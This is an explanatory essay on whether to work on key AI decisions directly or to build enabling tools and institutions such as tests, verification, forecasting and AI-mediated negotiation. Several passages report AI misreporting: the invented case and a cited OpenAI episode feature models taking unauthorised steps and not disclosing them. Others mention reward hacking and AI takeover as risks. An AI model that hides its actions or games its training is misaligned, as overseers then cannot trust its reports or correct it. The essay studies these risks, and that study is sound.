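# Influencing Key AI Decisions or Building the Tools and Institutions That Make Good Ones Easier

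## Two ways to influence the transition to advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) may reshape economies, governments and armies within a few decades, and perhaps much sooner. The transition to advanced AI is the period when this happens. People who want it to go well can try to improve particular decisions, such as whether a company trains or releases a dangerous model. They can also build technologies and institutions that make good decisions easier or bad ones less damaging. Both kinds of work compete for the same limited money and talent, so anyone allocating a budget or planning a career has to decide how much to put into each.

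### The training decision

To see the difference, suppose a company has one of the most capable AI models in the world and wants to build a much stronger one. Most of that work is training, which means feeding the model enormous amounts of data and practice tasks, on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Before the company starts, its safety team tests the current model. In most test runs the model does as instructed, but in a handful it takes an unauthorised step and leaves it out of its report. The team cannot tell whether the test was a bad one or whether the model has a tendency that a stronger successor would act on more competently. The chips are ready, two rivals may be about to start similar training runs, and the chief executive has to decide whether to go ahead.

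An adviser who persuades a chief executive to wait three months has taken the direct approach, which relies on the chief executive's trust. Someone taking the enabling approach might have spent the previous three years building a test so good that every safety team in the industry believes its results, which would give the company a clear answer to act on. Someone else might have built a way to check from outside whether rivals have started training, so that the chief executive can wait without fear of being the only one waiting. The people who build these tools may never have met the chief executive, and their work would be just as useful if someone else had the job.

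The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. This is an example of an unclear test result. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It was also delaying its largest planned run of that kind while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

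A release decision is different because the model already exists. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced such a decision in September and dropped a planned October launch after internal tests. In some of those tests, the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done.

The two enabling projects in the invented case also address real gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally. As for the rivals, OpenAI has promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but that promise does not provide a way to check that anyone follows them.

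Some terms from these episodes will recur. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused, scores a model's attempts at tasks and shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. One way it can fail is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the task was for. Timelines are estimates of how long until AI transforms the world. They are much shorter for people who expect an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress from AI doing AI research.

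### What counts as a high-stakes decision, and as each approach

A high-stakes decision is a choice by an identifiable person or body that could greatly change how the AI transition goes and is hard to reverse. Millions of workers gradually coming to rely on chatbots might change the transition a great deal, but it isn't a high-stakes decision because nobody decides it. A company's choice of subscription price isn't one either, because the company can change the price a week later.

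The training decision qualifies, though less obviously than it first appears, because in principle the company could stop the run halfway or delete the finished model. But in the meantime, staff start using the model to build the next one, the model can be stolen, and rivals who hear about it speed up. A decision to wait is much easier to reverse than a decision to train, at least as long as no rival uses the delay to pull ahead.

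The direct approach means trying to improve particular high-stakes decisions through people, advice, decision procedures or incentives. The enabling approach means building technologies and institutions that make good outcomes easier to achieve, whoever makes the decisions. It includes getting them adopted, because a test that no company uses has no effect.

Much of the enabling work concerns epistemic tools, such as AI forecasting and automatic source checking, which help people find out what is true or likely. Coordination tools, such as AI-assisted negotiation, help parties reach, trust and keep agreements. The device for checking on rivals is a form of verification, which is any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

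### The contrast in "The crucible"

*The crucible* (Cotton-Barratt, 2025) compares the two approaches. The title refers to the period in which AI begins to shape the world, and by the end of which some of the broad outlines of the future will be set. Cotton-Barratt expects technological progress to accelerate as AI automates research. AI systems, or organisations with AI deeply embedded in them, could be making the important decisions. It will also become far easier for a single person, organisation or AI system to gain lasting control over a large domain, even the whole world. Possible disasters include nuclear war, biological attack, a global dictatorship, and artificial agents taking control of the future from humans.

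The argument for the enabling side starts from the observation that stepping in early often works better than trying to block a disaster at the last moment. Cotton-Barratt extends this to the ideal case, in which there would be no acute high-stakes decisions because everything would pass through enough checks for people to catch and correct errors of judgement first. In the case of the training decision, outside testers might have noticed the unauthorised steps two models earlier, when the model was too weak to do much harm. Or the industry might have agreed in advance what a company does after an unclear result. The chief executive would still have to sign off, but the outcome of the transition would not depend on that decision.

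Cotton-Barratt writes that we are "not super close" to that world. For now, some decisions may be high-stakes, most likely those made by the leaders of major AI companies and national security bodies, according to the essay. These leaders may decide well or badly, or without anyone noticing that the decision was important. One focus is therefore to improve these decisions relatively directly, by helping good people get close to power, offering research and advice, improving decision-making structures and shaping incentives. The other is to build the technology and structures that the transition needs, from forecasting to biodefence, and to get them adopted.

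Cotton-Barratt sets out a worldview in the essay but does not try to prove it, admits to a nagging feeling that the lists leave something out, and offers no evidence for the guess about who will make the decisions. OpenAI's choices in August and September 2026 fit the part of that guess about companies but have little bearing on the part about national security.

The essay treats the two approaches as complementary. Avoiding dangers gives people time to build tools and institutions, and even early versions of the right tools may help people avoid dangers. The essay also warns against focusing too narrowly on any one danger or remedy. Even if the two approaches support each other, though, they can still compete for the same researcher's next five years.

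### An older distinction: broad and targeted

This contrast is similar to, but not quite the same as, an older one in the literature of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) argued for the importance of how the next millions or billions of years turn out, and distinguished broad attempts to shape that future from targeted ones. Broad attempts rely on unforeseeable benefits that spread from something generally good, such as better education for talented young people. Targeted attempts aim at a more specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Beckstead placed the two on a spectrum, with "teach our children to be good stewards of the future" somewhere in the middle.

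A talk from the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, comes closer to the contrast in "The crucible". Beckstead (2013) asked whether to focus on specific pivotal challenges or on humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. On a spectrum from broad work such as schooling to targeted work such as asteroid defence, the direct and enabling approaches to the AI transition are both well towards the targeted end. Someone who takes the enabling approach by building a trusted AI test is also addressing a foreseen problem, and can say beforehand what the test is for.

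This matters because the long-running arguments about broad and targeted work do not carry over unchanged. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a wiki entry on the movement's discussion site, collects several of them. In one, a thought experiment of Beckstead's, a man in 1500 reads a novel that features a telephone and wants future people to make the best use of rapid long-distance communication. He would waste his time drafting telephone designs, and would do better to become a teacher or to defend science against its enemies. This is a reasonable argument for broad work in 1500, but it is a weak objection to building AI tests in 2026, when there are models to test.

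The philosopher Toby Ord replied that comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead, since most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. He added that broad work gets tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, so targeted work is more neglected. This argument doesn't settle the choice between the direct and enabling approaches either, because generous spending on something like education is no reason to think that verification devices have enough funding.

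Beckstead's own view also changed. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), the interviewer reports that Beckstead had grown less sceptical of targeted changes. Beckstead asks how to arrange things so that "better choices are made at critical junctures". The answers cover individual judgement, collective judgement, and the values and influence of whoever is choosing, so they include much of both approaches.

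### Steps and paths

Part of the confusion is that "broad" has had several meanings. *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* (Wiblin 2015) lists six, including the length of the path to impact, the number of possible paths, and the range of future scenarios in which a path would work. The EA Forum entry keeps two dimensions, the number of causal steps between the work and its intended effect and the number of separate causal paths that lead there. Promoting peace has many steps and many paths, while handing out bed nets against malaria has few steps and one path, because people hang the nets and the nets keep mosquitoes off.

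On this scheme, "direct" and "indirect" refer to steps, while "narrow" and "broad" refer to paths. Cotton-Barratt (2015) used the words in the same way in *Comment on 'What is a 'broad intervention''*. "Direct" in that older sense means a short chain of steps, whereas the direct approach in this section is defined by its target, a particular decision. An intervention that is direct in one sense is often, but not necessarily, direct in the other.

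Enabling work can be extremely narrow. One example is a device for verifying a single treaty, in which two governments promise not to train models above a certain size. Engineers have to build a device that can distinguish a huge training run from ordinary computing, and experts on both sides have to trust it. Negotiators have to write it into the treaty, companies have to let inspectors install it, and somebody has to act when it raises an alarm. If the talks collapse, the device may be worth nothing. As an illustration, if each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

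In a comment on Wiblin's post, Cotton-Barratt was especially suspicious of projects like this, which depend on a long series of steps with no alternative route, because one mistake at any step can make the whole project fail. A forecasting tool that companies, ministries and newspapers all use may also depend on a long series of steps, but if one of them stops using it, it can still help the others.

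The calculation above also deserves some suspicion. Wiblin noted that what counts as a step is partly arbitrary and suggested, as a rule of thumb, counting only events less than 99% likely. A large enough benefit can also make up for a project's narrowness. For example, a one-in-three chance of making a treaty between two AI powers enforceable would be well worth pursuing.

### Four borderline cases

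The part of the definition that helps distinguish direct work from enabling work is "whoever decides". A project that helps only through particular decision-makers belongs to the direct approach, even if it involves software or a committee. Sorting projects by steps or paths doesn't separate the two kinds of work, and neither does sorting them into technology and everything else, although the lists in *The crucible* roughly follow that division.

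*A safety board inside one company* is direct work, though it resembles the institutions that count as enabling work, because it helps one set of leaders make decisions and they can overrule it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes such a board, the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards for the company's most capable models. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board of directors oversees those decisions. A group like this would start to become enabling if other companies copied its design, or if a law removed the leaders' power to overrule it.

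*A law requiring outside tests* is enabling, since it binds every large developer no matter who runs it. Illinois passed something close to this in July 2026. The law applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> basic arithmetic operations (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year. New York had asked for only one, when a developer grows large enough to fall under its law (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). In the same report, the trade group TechNet objects that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements, which is a fair worry while there is no test that everyone trusts.

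California approached this from the opposite direction. In September it passed two laws that set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That headline is a little misleading, because the laws do not require developers to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. Building the institution is still enabling work, but adoption is unfinished because using it remains mostly voluntary.

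Persuading one governor to sign such a law, however, looks a lot like the adviser's job in the training decision, even if the campaign takes a year. Wiblin observed that most plans have narrow and broad stretches, and gave lobbying as the example because everything depends on changing the law, after which many paths may open up. This section classifies a campaigner's work by its result, which here is a rule that will apply to future chief executives.

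*An AI briefing tool built for one minister* is direct influence, however clever the software. It does the adviser's job, and the benefit ends if the minister loses office. Cotton-Barratt might classify it differently, since the essay's key technologies include tools that give well-placed people a better understanding. If the builders make a version that any ministry can use, and ministries adopt it, the project becomes indirect influence.

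*Training future officials* is the hardest of the four to classify, but it counts as direct because it works by changing who decides. It does little good if someone else gets the post. In Wiblin's 2017 interview, Beckstead wanted more people in US government jobs relevant to AI for much the same sort of reason, and "The crucible" includes getting good people close to power among the ways to help key decisions go well. Training still resembles enabling work because it takes unusually long to have an effect and nobody can yet name the decision. The trainee has to get a government job, rise, be in the right post when the decision arrives, and remember the training. It also resembles Beckstead's example of a very broad intervention, which was education for talented youth. A permanent college that taught every incoming official how to read an AI safety test would fall on the enabling side, because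 it would be an institution in its own right.

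## The case for working on the decisions themselves

Working directly on key AI decisions appeals most to people who think a small group will soon make choices that everyone else has to live with. Their argument has four premises: a few bodies hold most of the power over frontier AI, some of their choices are hard to undo, those choices may come soon, and a modest improvement in even one of them is worth a great deal. Someone who accepts only three of these premises can still have good reason to work on something else.

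### The four premises

The evidence that few organizations hold the power is mostly about compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip. The middle estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that point. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so those companies have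 some power too, as does the US government, which has jurisdiction over the most prominent developers.

The five developers together probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest is used for other purposes, such as choosing what Instagram users see next, so it doesn't imply that there are many other developers at the frontier. But openly downloadable models such as DeepSeek's are not too far behind in quality, so one company's restraint doesn't bind everyone. The leaders' share is also growing. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow theirs a third faster than the total each year, which would give them about 80% within five years.

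Allan Dafoe, himself an advocate of the direct approach, raises a deeper objection to this premise. Dafoe is a political scientist who was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes some risks as structural. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, but it is hard to name anyone who could have prevented them by deciding differently. If the worst effects of AI are also structural, it won't help much that only a few companies have the chips.

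On the second premise, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways in which AI could make choices last. A ruler could build an automated army that is always loyal, and copy its values unchanged into every new machine. Two governments could bind themselves to a treaty that AI systems keep enforcing after both have come to regret it. Critics can fairly reply that most AI company decisions are not like this, since a company can usually withdraw a product or rewrite a policy. But 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, warns in *AI policy in the US government* that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than changing a corporate practice. The premise holds if only a few choices are irreversible, but then the adviser has to recognise those few in time.

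Timing matters because influence over decision-makers doesn't last. An adviser's friendship with a chief executive is worth little if the decision comes in fifteen years, when someone else will probably have the job. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and that hard-to-reverse decisions would then arrive in rapid succession. It also cites Robert F. Kennedy, who believed that if the group handling the Cuban missile crisis had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* disputes this third premise by rejecting "fast takeoff" scenarios altogether. If it is right, there is more time to build institutions, and today's decision-makers are more likely to have retired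 before the key decisions arrive.

The fourth premise is that some government agencies and powerful companies have such large effects that even small improvements in their reasoning matter a lot, according to 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*. Dafoe makes a historical version of this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that a lot depends in crises on the ideas and character of the people making the decisions. He also raises the main objection, which is that those people have less freedom than they appear to have. In his image, new technology opens a door, and military and economic competition forces everyone through it. If the chief executive in the training decision waits, and investors promptly install someone who won't, the adviser has achieved very little. Dafoe's response is to look for places where these pressures won't fully counteract a change,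 which is sensible but assumes that people can identify them.

### Dafoe's asset-decision model

Most researchers will never be present when important AI decisions are made. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe uses a two-stage model to explain how their work could still matter. Researchers first produce assets, and later somebody, who might be an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general or a head of state, draws on those assets to make an important decision. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative worldview, and competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard.

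Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than written answers to specific questions, such as making researchers more competent, giving thoughtful people more authority, and training and placing newcomers. He uses the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable because it produces such answers, as vaccine research is valuable because it produces a vaccine. He thinks the written product accounts for more of the value in technical AI safety, but still less than half. He gives no calculation for either figure, and at the time he ran an institute that trained such newcomers.

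Dafoe's best argument is historical. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need some form of global control. But when governments attempted it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on Soviet and American bargaining, espionage, technical details and the quirks of a few individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and the financier Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it poorly. Nobody could have planned for all that in 1913. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, is "almost guaranteed to fail". Trying to write one is still worthwhile, because the people who try will know the subject when somebody needs a plan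 quickly.

The story supports general preparation at least as well as the direct approach, although Dafoe concludes that experts need trusted access to the powerful. If nobody can predict which decision will come up or who will make it, the best assets are those that would be useful for many decisions. *The US AI policy landscape* applies the same reasoning to careers. It advises newcomers to consider jobs outside AI and build general knowledge of policy, because it is hard to predict when and where the key decisions will happen. Some of Dafoe's assets also help whoever makes the decision. For example, a working verification device is a technical solution in his sense, and building one is enabling work.

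So the model does not determine which of the two approaches to take, but Dafoe does say what should favor each one. The more someone expects one AI system to gain a decisive advantage soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. The more AI resembles electricity or the computer, the more widely the risks and the opportunities to reduce them are spread. In a footnote, Dafoe adds that the product model fits better once a problem is clear and urgent. By that standard, the 80% figure may already be too high for some problems. For example, a company that has to interpret an unclear test result this month needs an answer more than a larger field of researchers.

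### Four methods, applied to the training decision

*The crucible* lists four ways, besides technology, to make key decisions more likely to go well. Each could help the chief executive in the training decision, who has to judge how much the model's unreported, unauthorised steps matter.

Getting capable, well-meaning people into positions of influence has to start long before the decision. Ideally, the head of the safety team is willing to be unpopular and has had the chief executive's trust for years. On the government side, the Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A fellow in a federal agency could not make the company's decision, but might take the chief executive's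 call asking whether the government will press rivals to wait too. 80,000 Hours argues that junior staff can matter in this way because their bosses often defer to experts.

Choosing whom to support is harder. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe looks for people who understand the full stakes, care about safety, and have the competence and wisdom to act on it. His examples are Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. It may be worth comparing his view of them with independent assessments, since they co-founded the company that employs him.

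GovAI supplies research and advice. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its staff gave AI companies feedback in 2025 on their safety frameworks, which set out the levels of risk a company considers unacceptable and how it will stay below them. One GovAI team looked at companies that judge their risks relative to their competitors', and raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a rival has released something. The chief executive will be tempted to reason this way, with two rivals about to start training.

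Another project tried to convert test results into estimates of risk. Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher, supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar middle estimates, but with high uncertainty. A comparable estimate of the risk from unauthorised steps would help the chief executive far more than knowing that they happened in a handful of runs.

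Better decision procedures can help even when no one involved knows the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute designs and tests forecasting techniques and tries to get policymakers and nonprofits to use them, according to 80,000 Hours. In the training decision, each member of the safety team could write down the probability that a second test will reproduce the problem before hearing what anyone else thinks. They could then compare reasons and revise their numbers over several rounds, as in the Delphi method, a long-established way of combining expert judgements. The chief executive could also agree beforehand what result would stop the run. Forecasting research has made most progress on well-defined questions about the near future, which include the result of a retest next month but not how dangerous the finished model will be. It is also unclear how much decisions inside large organisations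 improve when forecasts are better.

Incentives may matter more than all this advice, because waiting is expensive. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for chips in two of xAI's data centres. On similar terms, leaving the chips idle for three months would cost as much as $3.75 billion, although a company would more likely use them to serve customers. A data-centre owner could reduce the cost of waiting by letting its customer postpone part of the rental.

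OpenAI's structure, which placed its commercial business under a nonprofit's board so that profits would not take precedence over its mission, is an attempt to change incentives from within. 80,000 Hours doubts that this does enough, but prefers it to a conventional company structure. Such a board will affect the training decision only if the chief executive believes it would step in. The European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, is a public programme with a similar aim. It applies whoever is chief executive, so it belongs with the enabling work.

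### What influencing a decision is worth

The value of any of these projects can be written as a product:

V = p × r × Δq × S

Here *p* is the chance that the decision arises, and *r* is the chance that the project then reaches the decision-makers in time to matter. Δ*q* is how much the project changes the chance of a good choice if it does. The stakes, *S*, are the difference in value between a good choice and a bad one.

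Suppose there is a 30% chance that a particular company faces something like the training decision in the next three years. An adviser has a 5% chance of getting a proper hearing and, if heard, raises the chance of a good choice by 10 percentage points. The bad choice adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. The adviser's work then saves 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 150 expected lives. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when one of them changes and the others stay the same.

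| Factor | Low value | High value | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the decision arises | 10% | 60% | 50 to 300 |
| Chance of reaching those who decide | 0.5% | 20% | 15 to 600 |
| Change in the chance of a good choice | −5 points | +20 points | −75 to 300 |
| Stakes, in expected lives | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 15 to 1,500 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, but some factors are more uncertain than others, and with these ranges the result depends most on the stakes. The stakes are the same for everyone who works on the same decision, so someone choosing between advising this chief executive and building a better test for the same safety team can ignore *S*, and can ignore *p* too. The comparison then depends mainly on the chance of reaching the people who decide, which varies fortyfold in the table. The change in the chance of a good choice also matters because it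 is the only factor that can be negative, and when it is, better access and higher stakes increase the damage.

### Many applicants, few posts

A common objection is that influential jobs are scarce. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and hosted 81 seasonal fellows, or 74 by the count in its director's note. That is roughly one place for every 220 applications, and someone who gets a three-month fellowship is still far from holding power. 80,000 Hours notes that White House posts are among the hardest to get and often go to people with long-standing relationships in government. Many other jobs are open only to supporters of one party.

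The objection is to the fourth premise, because the adviser's impact is only the improvement over whoever would otherwise have had the job. If the adviser raises the chance of a good choice by 10 points and the runner-up would have raised it by 8, the adviser adds only 2 points, and the 150 lives become 30. The same reasoning can also favour applying. If the runner-up would have lowered the chance by 5 points, the adviser makes a difference of 15 points, worth 225 lives. But most applicants probably think they are better than the runner-up, and some of them must be wrong.

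Institutions can still lack experts even when fellowships are competitive. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, describes expertise inside key institutions, especially government bodies, as uncomfortably scarce. About 60% of the fellowship's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later, so the fellowship does seem to lead to work in the field. State governments are less competitive than Washington. The objection also applies less to research and decision procedures, since a company can adopt a good procedure from someone who never held an influential post.

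### When the adviser may be wrong

It would be more troubling if the adviser got a hearing and recommended the worse option. Suppose the chief executive would choose well 60% of the time alone, but always follows an adviser who is right 55% of the time. The chance of a good choice falls by 5 points, the low value in the table, so the adviser's work leads to an expected loss of 75 lives. The people involved might not notice. 80,000 Hours warns people considering government work that it can be hard to know whether a policy they helped to enact did any good.

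Even a popular choice that seems obvious can fail to achieve its aim. In the 2010s, American voters broadly supported federal action on opioids, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. Those laws mainly addressed prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl kept increasing deaths until 2022. AI policy may be more prone to this problem, since *Radical Optionality* describes it as decision-making under extreme uncertainty about the technology's capabilities, dangers and benefits. In the training decision, waiting could be the wrong choice, even though it looks safe, because a less careful rival might use the three months to take the lead.

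The best reply is that an adviser doesn't have to know whether the company should train the model, because it is often enough to suggest steps that make sense either way, such as repeating the test under different conditions or training a smaller model first. These steps cost much less than a long delay, and they leave the decision open until there is more evidence. But the team has already run its best test and could not interpret the result. Running it again may not help much, and if nobody has built a better test, three months is probably too short to build one.

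## The case for building tools and institutions

The simplest reason to build tools and institutions early is that engineers may have to start work on a better test, for example, years before a chief executive needs it. The full case also claims that the order in which technologies arrive greatly affects how dangerous they are, and that people with no access to company leaders or ministers can change that order.

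### From Bostrom's sequence to AI tools

The first claim goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which discusses dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom doubted that bans could prevent them all, because somebody will probably develop any technology that promises large profits. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. Bostrom thought people had more power over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over their order. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, this means doing more work on vaccines, protective gear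 and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as much as possible.

The policy depends on sorting technologies correctly, which is difficult. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, among the technologies worth promoting. He included it because it could help with other dangers, and because humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is enthusiastic about most technology but treats superintelligent AI as the main reason for caution.

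Buterin named his version of the idea d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. OpenAI's board had just tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Buterin saw this as a warning about plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Anyone who hopes to improve the future by advising such a group should take that warning seriously. Buterin prefers technologies that make defence easier than attack, as mountains did for Switzerland. For example, the faster a country can make vaccines, the less reason it has to go after people who spread a disease. A follow-up, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", which is nearly the definition of the enabling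 approach.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt then applied the idea to AI itself in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think many more people should work on speeding up particular uses of AI, which they sort into epistemic tools, coordination tools and tools aimed at a specific risk, such as pandemics or misaligned AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that slowing down risky kinds of AI also deserves some effort, but that it is less promising and less neglected.

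### What a tool can do for the person deciding

A tool can improve a decision by giving decision-makers more information, by giving them a new option, or by making the good option easier. In the training decision, a better test might run the same tasks thousands of times and change one detail at a time. If the model omits unauthorised steps from its reports only when it has reason to think nobody will check, the omissions are probably not the result of a badly designed test. But a clearer result won't change the decision if the chief executive will train the next model regardless.

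Even a chief executive who believes the result can only go ahead or wait alone while two rivals catch up. All three companies might prefer to wait as long as the others do, but they would need a way to make that deal without giving away secrets and a way to check that everyone is keeping it.

Tools can also make waiting cheaper. If AI systems did most of the safety team's follow-up research and finished it in three weeks instead of three months, the cost of idle chips might fall from $3.75 billion to less than $0.9 billion. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope for a bigger effect across the whole field of AI safety. It may be impossible to make alignment good enough in time without automation, which might reduce the problem to using enough computing power.

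The formula for an adviser's value also works for a tool, except that one tool can help with several decisions. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of facing a decision like the training one. A better test has a 10% chance of being ready and in use by then. If used, it would raise the chance of a good choice by 3 percentage points. With 100,000 expected deaths at stake each time, the test would save 5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 100,000 = 450 expected lives, compared with 150 for the adviser.

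These numbers are as invented as the adviser's, and different ones could reverse the result. The adviser does better if the chance that the test is ready and in use falls below about 3.3%. The adviser also saves more lives per person if building the test takes twenty people. The case for building is strongest when a small team can make something that many decision-makers will use for years.

### Three tools, step by step

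Forethought's series *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, published in early 2026, proposes tools that near-term AI could power. Most of them do not yet exist in the form described. The series covers epistemic and coordination tools but none aimed at a specific risk, so the pandemic example below comes from Buterin.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes a forecasting tool that starts from a question in ordinary language. A chief executive might type "How dangerous will our next model be?", which is too vague to score. The software suggests several precise versions, such as whether a retest by the end of June will find unauthorised steps in more than 1% of runs. For each version, a model specially trained in forecasting looks for a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, such as earlier models that failed the same kind of test. It then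 searches for anything that makes this case different, perhaps using the company's private data, and produces a probability. Finally, the software explains the answers and how the precise questions differ from what the chief executive wanted to know.

Forecasting suits AI training because forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. One standard method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Developers can train a model to reduce that penalty over thousands of questions. However, some of the most important questions are unlike anything in the past, and language models often fail to identify them. A forecasting tool could warn users about topics where its record is weak, but it has no record on how models more capable than any so far will behave.

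A companion tool would explore what might happen after each choice by running hundreds of simulated futures. In each one, AI systems would play the rivals, the investors and the government, while another would act as a "game master" and judge what follows from their moves. The chief executive could compare the futures that begin with waiting and those that begin with training. These simulations are much harder to check than a forecast. If the game master systematically underestimates how quickly rivals respond, all the simulations will make waiting look too safe, and people may not notice the error for years.

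Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on tools for personal decisions describes how such material could reach a busy person. A "deep briefing" system would read the relevant emails and documents, map who cares about the decision and how much power they have, look for precedents, and test each option for weak points. It would then write a short brief that gives a confidence level for each claim and lets the reader expand any part. Current models do worst when the right answer depends heavily on the details of the situation, as it does in the training decision.

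The coordination tool, automated negotiation, would help the company reach an agreement with its rivals. The chief executive's company might be willing to wait up to six months if the others did too, while one rival would wait up to four and the other up to two. None of them would want to disclose its limit, because that might reveal how far ahead it is or how worried it is about its own model. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a process in which each party explains its position to an AI delegate that works only for that party. The delegates talk to a neutral mediator, which can use each side's information without sharing it with the others. In this example, the mediator would find that all three companies would accept two months and propose that. Each delegate would then take the proposal back to its company with an analysis of the trade-offs,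 and the humans would accept or refuse.

Two months is just the simplest deal. The most reluctant company might agree to four months if the others shared the results of their safety tests. In a recorded conversation about the 2025 essay, Vaintrob explains that human negotiators can manage only a few rounds of proposals, and often leave parties out because the process is so complicated. AI delegates could go through a huge number of proposals and handle agreements with far more parts.

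The companies would also have to trust the mediator. *LLMs as trusted mediators* applies the idea to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading developers, each of which sends the mediator an encrypted account of its position. The scheme relies on attestation, a cryptographic proof that the agreed code is running in the agreed environment, so nobody has to trust whoever operates the machine. Forethought judges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations doesn't exist yet. Even with perfect security, the most reluctant company could lie to the mediator, saying that its limit is one month, and get a shorter wait. Mathematical results show that no design can entirely remove this temptation without giving up many good deals. Forethought suggests starting with low-stakes negotiations, such as setting the temperature of an office.

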